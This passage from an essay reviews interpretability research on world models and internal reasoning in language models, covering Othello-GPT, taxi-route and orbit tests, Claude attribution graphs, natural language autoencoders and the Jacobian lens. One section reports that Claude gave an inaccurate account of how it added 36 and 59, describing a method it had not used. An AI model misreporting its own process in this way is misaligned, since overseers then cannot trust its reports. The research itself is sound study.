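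The board does not explain everything the network does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to rely on simpler rules. Yet edits to the network's model of the board still worked in endgames, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms, only some of which use the board.

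### What fixes the content of a state

Passing these tests does not settle whether a state represents a square on a board or only a pattern in a list of tokens. Philosophers have several theories of what gives a state its content, and these theories imply different answers for Othello-GPT.

On informational theories, a state is about whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Probes provide direct evidence of what information a model's states carry. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that, if representing means carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. However, informational theories have trouble explaining error. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true, so the theory must be extended to allow false representations.

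According to causal theories, what a state represents depends on what causes it. Tokens cause Othello-GPT's states, and the network never has contact with a disc. One version was trained on championship games, so real boards were an indirect cause of its states. Another was trained on random games that a computer program generated. A strict causal theory could therefore imply that two networks with similar activations differ in what they represent.

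According to structural theories, a state represents things the way a map does, because relations among its parts mirror relations among the things it represents. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they plotted the directions their probes used for the 64 squares, neighbouring squares formed a distorted grid. But probes of an untrained network also gave a jumbled grid, so the shape alone is weak evidence.

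Function-based theories explain representation by what a state is for. The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines this idea with the other theories. On his account, a representation stands in a relation to the world that the system can exploit, and internal processes use it to perform a task. This fits Othello-GPT well, since the board states presumably grew stronger in training because they helped to predict legal moves. The account is harder to apply to a chatbot because, as Harding points out, a chatbot goes through several kinds of training with different objectives, so it is less clear which task gives its states their function.

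### Chess, colours and places

Othello has fixed rules and a small board, so researchers have looked for similar structure in richer settings. Adam Karvonen's *Emergent world models and latent variable estimation in chess-playing language models* (2024) reports that a model trained on real chess games represents the board internally. It also reports that the model estimates the players' skill, which isn't shown on the board but helps predict their next moves.

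In *Language models represent space and time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. Recovering a city's coordinates with a probe does not show that the model uses them to answer a question about travel.

In a 2022 experiment that Yetman describes, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick used a GPT model's answers to test whether it captures the relations between colours. They gave the model 60 examples pairing colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. Then they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model is very unlikely to have seen these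 pairs in training, yet it still scored 36%. When they assigned names at random, which destroyed the relations, the score fell to 13%. The model was often wrong, but it clearly used the relations between colours.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a model that gives good directions must have a good map. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, another from the shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks.

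All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every next turn they chose was legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time for pairs of places not in its training data. A linear probe could read the current intersection from each model's activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to explain why legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a column is a legal choice until it is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions. Very different positions can also allow the same next moves, so a good test has to look at longer sequences of moves.

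The researchers devised two tests. The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A model should accept the same continuations after both routes. The distinction test uses two situations and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are possible in only one of them. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each step a probability above 1%. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a model's choices with the legal option it ranked lowest. They ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT.

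| Training data | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes or games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1% |
| Random legal Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% |

A perfect world model would score 1 on both of these stricter tests. The Othello-GPT trained on random games, the best-known example of a world model, scores nearly 1 on both. The version trained on championship games has the same design but fails them.

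Vafa and colleagues wrote a program that drew a map from each taxi model's routes. It used real streets wherever it could and added a false street only when a route required one. The map for the random-walk model contained streets whose labels contradicted their direction, such as one marked northwest that headed east, and many that would have to pass over other streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional mistakes do not explain the model's false streets.

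Some of the poor scores may reflect the training data more than missing knowledge. A model trained on expert games learns that experts avoid bad moves, so it may give a legal but bad move less than a 1% chance. Earlier moves can also reveal how strong the players are, as in Karvonen's chess model, and a good predictor should then predict different continuations from identical boards. Neither explanation fits the random-walk model well, because it was trained on routes that followed no strategy and still treated identical situations differently half the time.

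The same researchers gave large language models a puzzle about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues meant the same thing, it usually gave inconsistent verdicts on which statements could follow. The test is very strict, because a model fails a case if its verdicts on any of five further statements are inconsistent. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would also score about 0.21. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 was unreliable, but not whether its representation of the seating was incoherent or it made errors in using a coherent one.

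### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

A good map should also help with tasks nobody had in mind when drawing it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton explained the paths with a law that also applies to many other problems:

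F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalises instead of reading its activations. They trained copies of the model on 100 small sets of examples in which each answer depended only on the planet's state (its mass, relative position and relative velocity). A few examples never determine all the other answers, but a model that organises orbits by physical state should give similar answers for similar states. This model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

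In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues gave the model the force on each planet in our solar system at 1% of the recorded points, and its estimates for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The program found a different law for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When the answers came from a simple method with access to the true states, the program found Newton's law every time.

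A planet's own mass barely affects its path, so positions alone may not be enough for a model to work out the force. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system, so that only the distance varied within a system. A more serious limitation is that the training task never required forces, since an ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be, as Kepler showed. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a deeper law, but it does little to show that a transformer could not learn one.

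In the same paper, the researchers returned to Othello and trained a model to draw the board. The board it drew often had some squares wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had recovered "enough of" the board to choose a move. On new tasks, models also tended to treat alike different boards that allowed the same next moves.

This can be reconciled with the probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly, because a model can contain information about the whole board without relying on it first when it learns something new. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 training games, while Vafa and colleagues' test of generalisation gave a model only 100 examples. The earlier training still helped with new tasks. A transformer that had learned to predict moves later learned to identify which colour held more squares with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4%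 for one that started from scratch.

### Replies and larger models

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the orbit model lacked some helpful assumptions, such as that space is smooth. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it never learned a complete map of them. The reply also reports that the amount of context controls which world model a transformer learns. This may be because a model that sees a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse, while one that sees only the last few positions has to work out how the motion is changing, which is closer to Newton's approach.

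Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. Together with the taxi results, this suggests that a network's design and its training data both affect how coherent its internal model becomes. These findings also weaken the claims that prediction alone must produce a world model and that it never can.

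There is much less evidence for large general-purpose models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, although their training text contained a great deal of physics. The trial was small, with five solar systems and models from 2025, but it suggests that a model may be able to state a law and still not recognise when to apply it.

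### World models and local regularities

Some researchers describe Othello-GPT's computations as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules with no coherent model behind them. Vafa and colleagues think their results support this description. Yet the edits show that the network has states for individual squares and that its moves depend on them. The description and this evidence are compatible if some narrow rules compute the states of the squares and others compute moves from those states.

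Yetman gives the example of Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. She might use a map, or she might know that taking every second right turn leads to the school from anywhere in the area. Either method would get her there, so we can't tell from her arrival which one she used. We could tell if a road were closed, which is essentially the detour test, because the map would still help her and the rule would not.

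But Yetman also points out that robustness depends on the surroundings. The rule about right turns works from many starting points, and a map fails if every road is closed, so we can't distinguish a map from a rule by setting a number of disturbances it must withstand.

A table of stored games has a separate entry for every history, even when two histories lead to the same board. A complete world model represents all those histories as one state, which the system can use for any task that depends on the board. Networks fall between these extremes, and they can be closer to a complete world model in one respect than in another. The random-walk model tells different places apart almost perfectly but recognises the same place only half the time. The Othello-GPT trained on random games does both, yet similar models rely on only part of the board when they learn a new task from a few examples.

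A world model differs from a set of local regularities largely in degree, and the degree can vary even within a single network. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of the game.

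## How models work out answers inside the network

Probes and interventions can show that a network represents something, such as the state of an Othello board, but evidence of thinking must also show the steps from one representation to the next. Researchers look for these steps by tracing circuits, which are small sets of connected components, such as attention heads and neurons, that together carry out a particular task.

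One of the simplest circuits, the induction head, completes repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan, and "Michael" appears again later. In an early layer, one attention head marks "Jordan" as following "Michael". In a later layer, another head starts from the second "Michael", finds the token with that mark and raises the score for "Jordan". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, points out that the same circuit also completes repeated sequences of random tokens. It is therefore a general procedure that does not depend on an association between two particular words.

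### Attribution graphs

Circuits in large models are harder to find, partly because a single neuron often seems to have several unrelated functions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to get around this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, which the researchers infer from the texts that activate them.

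The researchers can use these features to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its links show how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others. The researchers remove the nodes that hardly affect the answer and group related ones, which leaves a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

The second network imitates the first imperfectly, so each graph also contains "error nodes" for whatever the features miss. The graph also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. The graph is therefore only a hypothesis about how the original model works. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

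Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their paper presents these successes. The examples show that certain mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common those mechanisms are.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have stored the answer to this question, or it may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

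When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers also replaced the intermediate step. They ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the sentence still contained "Dallas". A stored answer to the question about Dallas cannot explain this. The model's internal state for Texas meets all three of Harding's criteria for a representation and leads to another state with content, so this is a small example of thinking in the permissive sense.

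A similar experiment suggests that the parts of such a computation can be recombined. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the model used many of the same features in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. In a separate edit, they changed "small" to "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot". Another edit changed only the language of the answer. However, the synonym edit worked only when they made the new features several times stronger than they are in ordinary text.

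### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that writes one token at a time can still choose the end of a line in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

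These features influenced the words in between as well as the rhyme. The "rabbit" features helped select "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed them, the model changed the wording to lead up to "habit". Changing the features at other tokens had no effect on the rhyme, so the model seems to have chosen the rhyme when it reached the line break.

The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

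The result is a counterexample to the claim that a system which produces one token at a time cannot plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan's maze models failed to learn to look ahead, but Claude had learned to in at least some poems. Claude had been through both pretraining and post-training, so the experiment cannot show in which phase it learned to look ahead. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the features may not capture all of its plans.

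### Translating activations into text

In an attribution graph, researchers have to decide what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to write the descriptions instead. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and describes it in a few paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation comes to the original, and the reconstructor also learns to reduce the error. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

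share explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score measures how numerically close the reconstructed activations are to the originals, and the missing 20 to 40% may still affect what the model does.

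The score doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on ordinary summaries of text, which alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, they added a penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable.

The researchers tested the method on the carrot couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that this model also chose its rhyme early. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activation. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

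The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending with a mouse "in a house of a cat". Still, the change from rabbits to mice is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. The edit may have failed in other cases because the plan is spread over several tokens, because it matters more at a different layer, or because the reconstructor loses part of it.

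The descriptions also contain invented details. One description of the carrot couplet referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the theme even when the specifics are wrong. A description of a text about a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king whom the text never mentions. A reader can catch these errors by comparing the description with the prompt, but has no such check for claims about what the model is thinking. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), therefore recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes and using other methods to confirm what they suggest.

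### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and indicates that the sum ends in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and the model answers 95. Most schoolchildren would instead add the last digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

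But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. Its account is therefore poor evidence of how it adds. Something like thinking may still have taken place, because a system can pass through states that represent something without being able to describe them.

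The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that do not look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped Claude predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and Claude correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the last digit comes from 9 + 9.

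This intervention tested only the path for the last digit, in a citation rather than in the original sum. But it also showed that the model uses the same small piece of arithmetic in very different situations, which the sum alone could not show. In each situation, other parts of the network have to detect that the text calls for addition and identify which numbers to add. The researchers could not explain how those parts do this.

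### Small networks that discover a rule

When the task is narrow enough, a network can learn a fully general method. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and four other researchers trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network's "clock" had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 gave 13 instead of 126.

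The network first memorised its examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden improvement grokking. It happened only when training also penalised large parameters, which favours simple, general solutions over a long list of stored answers.

By examining the network's parameters and removing parts of it, the researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. It represented each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, so that 113 steps made a full circle, and it added angles using formulas familiar from school trigonometry, such as:

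cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then gave every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = sum over several values of k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The number k determines how quickly the angle turns. When c is the correct answer, every term in the sum equals 1. A single value of k would not be reliable, as the scores of three possible answers to 55 + 71 show:

| Possible answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 30 | Total |
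|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 62 | −0.91 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

With k = 1, the score for 12 is almost as high as the score for 13. With k = 30, 12 scores far lower, but 62 comes very close to 13. Only 13, the correct answer, scores high with both values of k. The values 1 and 30 are just examples, and the real network combined five values of k.

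The researchers also found that the general method developed before the sudden improvement. They removed it at various points in training to see how well the network did from memory alone, and removed everything else to see how well the method worked by itself. The method grew gradually, and accuracy on new sums jumped when the penalty on large parameters cleared away the memorised answers.

This is strong evidence that training can move a transformer from storing cases to using a rule that covers all of them. But this task has only 12,769 possible sums, and the network learned nothing else. Arithmetic comes up only occasionally in general text, so training on such text favors a single elegant method much less strongly.

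### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four general language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They found the relevant parts of the network by copying activations from one problem into another. The resulting circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In this circuit, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer.

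In each of those layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, did most of the computation. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule, or heuristic. One neuron, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as whether a number is even. Each rule fits many answers, but together they can single out one. If one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both, and further rules can raise the score of 158 above the other two.

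To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons belonging to one type of heuristic. Accuracy on problems to which the heuristic applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the problems to which the heuristic applied because several types of heuristic contribute to each answer. Switching off neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

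The researchers also examined why the models sometimes get sums wrong. On average, the problems that a model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so the errors did not come from too few heuristics applying, as the researchers had suspected. Instead, the matching neurons promoted the correct answer less strongly, a kind of failure that a schoolbook method would not produce.

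The models do arithmetic by combining many responses to familiar kinds of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that this is neither a robust algorithm nor the recall of memorised answers. Their conclusion counts against both the crudest kind of pattern matching, in which a model only retrieves stored text, and the idea that these models had learned the general rule for arithmetic. The models' method is closer to pattern matching in the broader sense.

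Like the small network, Llama reaches an answer by adding up signals that would be inconclusive alone. But in the small network each signal follows one formula for every pair of numbers, while in Llama each heuristic covers only some problems and sometimes fails to respond to problems it should cover. Claude's method for 36 + 59 lies between the two. It only estimates the size of the sum, but its table of last digits is an exact part of the schoolbook method, and it uses that table in many different contexts.

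The models in this study also treated each number up to about 1,000 as a single token, so they never received its digits separately. The schoolbook method works digit by digit, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models given single digits might have learned something different. They also note that people defined the heuristic types, which may therefore reflect what people find easy to recognise.

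### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When Anthropic's researchers raised the feature's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the game board. Principled understanding connects many facts through a single rule. Their main example is the network that learned modular addition.

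Different mechanisms within the same model can belong to different tiers. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and differ greatly in quality. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general, while another responds to the name and raises the score of "basketball". Stored phrases and crude shortcuts can contribute to an answer alongside a general rule, or override that rule.

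Beckmann and Queloz cite a study that partly separated these mechanisms by distinguishing parts of a network that matter for many inputs from parts that matter for only a few. When the researchers removed the specialised parts, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

People also rely on shortcuts, so a mixture of methods does not rule out understanding. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice and override a shortcut, and that people look for simpler principles that explain more, as scientists do. Models seem to have little central control of this kind. But much everyday human thinking would not meet the standard of science either. The argument is a reason for caution in trusting a model's answers, but a much weaker reason to deny that the model has thoughts.

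### How much of a model researchers can explain

A convincing explanation of a circuit can still be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the scientists had deliberately left out a statistical correction. Similarly, probes and even some interventions can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against clear alternatives.

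The best results above include tests of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues compared the neurons they had identified with other neurons, and Lindsey and colleagues predicted a specific new answer, such as "Sacramento", which a network with random parameters would have almost no chance of giving. These tests support the explanation of the step the researchers changed, but they leave most of the network unexplained.

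A complete explanation is difficult even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes work at the Alignment Research Center on networks trained for simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

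Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more optimistic. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting their positive and negative activations separately. The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also finds that individual neurons are predictable and easy to describe.

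Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. It also reports that Hilton thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata's estimate and Hilton's could both be roughly right, because researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the neurons that mattered for arithmetic, but needed further experiments to show how those neurons combine to solve a problem as simple as 226 − 68.

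## Unspoken concepts that a model can report and reason with

When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a method it had not used. People often cannot explain how they do things either, such as recognising a face or keeping their balance. But they can say what they plan to cook tonight, and they can change the plan if the shop has no eggs.

Global workspace theory is one proposed explanation of this difference. Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how neurons might implement it. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems, such as those for vision, language and movement, which mostly work in parallel and in isolation. At any moment, a little of their information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available to all of them. A person can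 then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it to solve an unfamiliar problem. Information that never enters the workspace can still guide behaviour, but only in routine ways. Ned Block called availability for report and reasoning "access consciousness", to distinguish it from subjective experience. Some defenders of the theory think consciousness is nothing more than this availability, but the theory can also be used just to explain which information a system can report and reason with.

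Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it in this limited way to study Anthropic's Claude models. They first looked for internal states that a model could put into words, then tested whether the model also used those states to reason silently.

### The Jacobian lens

An older tool, the logit lens, converts an activation from a middle layer directly into scores for words, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works well near the end of the network but often gives nonsense in earlier layers, which encode information differently. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do.

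A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case it records how much each number in the model's final state would change if someone slightly changed each number in an earlier activation. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it for a thousand ordinary texts and took the average:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t)

Here h is the state of the residual stream, and the average covers all the texts, all positions t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Later positions are included because a concept may affect a word that the model writes much later. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

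lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

J × h estimates the activation's usual effect on the final state, "norm" rescales that estimate, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn final states into token scores. These scores rank the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say each word, now or later.

The average matters because a concept has different effects in different texts. A state that represents France might make "Paris" more likely in a geography quiz and "cheese" more likely in a restaurant review. Over many texts, these specific effects should largely average out, leaving the general tendency to say "France".

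The blog post *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher.

The J-lens assigns each token a direction in the model's activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any activation. But Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 directions are usually active at once, so they define the J-space as the activations that a small number of directions, typically no more than 25, can produce together. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most about 10% of its variance. The J-space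 is meaningful only from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly show the next token.

### Naming a sport

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the J-lens. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

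This is to be expected, since the lens picks out directions that affect what a model says. The researchers therefore tested whether other information about the same concept would work as well. To get a fuller representation of a concept, they asked the model to talk about it, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6 to 7% of the variance of the result lay in the J-space. When they swapped only this part, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

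The researchers had scaled both parts to the same size, which favours the J-space part because it is normally only about a quarter as long as the rest. But scaling does not seem to explain the result. In a related experiment, the model had to report a concept that the researchers had added to its activations, and the part outside the J-space produced few correct reports even when added at several times the strength.

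### Calculating while copying

The lens is useful for studying thinking because it can show more than what the model is about to say. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read its activations in the middle of the word "crookedly". The lens first showed words such as "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. In the last layers it showed "edly", the end of the word the model was copying. Neither number appeared in Claude's output.

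The target concept almost never appeared when the researchers didn't tell the model to think about something. When they told the model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they asked for it, but more often than when they said nothing. People also find it hard not to think of a white bear when told not to. But just mentioning a concept sometimes activated it almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it, so some of what looks like deliberate control may only be a response to the word.

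### Unspoken steps that change the answer

The strongest evidence that models reason with these states comes from questions with a hidden middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. If the swap had only made the model more likely to say "ant", it would not have produced the number 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the middle step produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

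Swaps of the middle step (the animal) took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer (the number), which suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals changed the answer directly, both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

The researchers also built probes for the middle steps without the J-lens, by comparing activations across prompts that hinted at the same concept in different ways. Only about 10 to 15% of a probe's variance lay in the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28% of trials, but this fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their original values. Most of the rest's effect therefore also passed through the J-space. This is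 better evidence than the sports experiment because the researchers found the concepts without a tool that selects for speech.

Similarly, when Opus 4.5 worked out the longer calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the readings in that order, followed by the answer, 49. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "night", replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light". The replacement also changed the word before the rhyme, much as in the rabbit poem.

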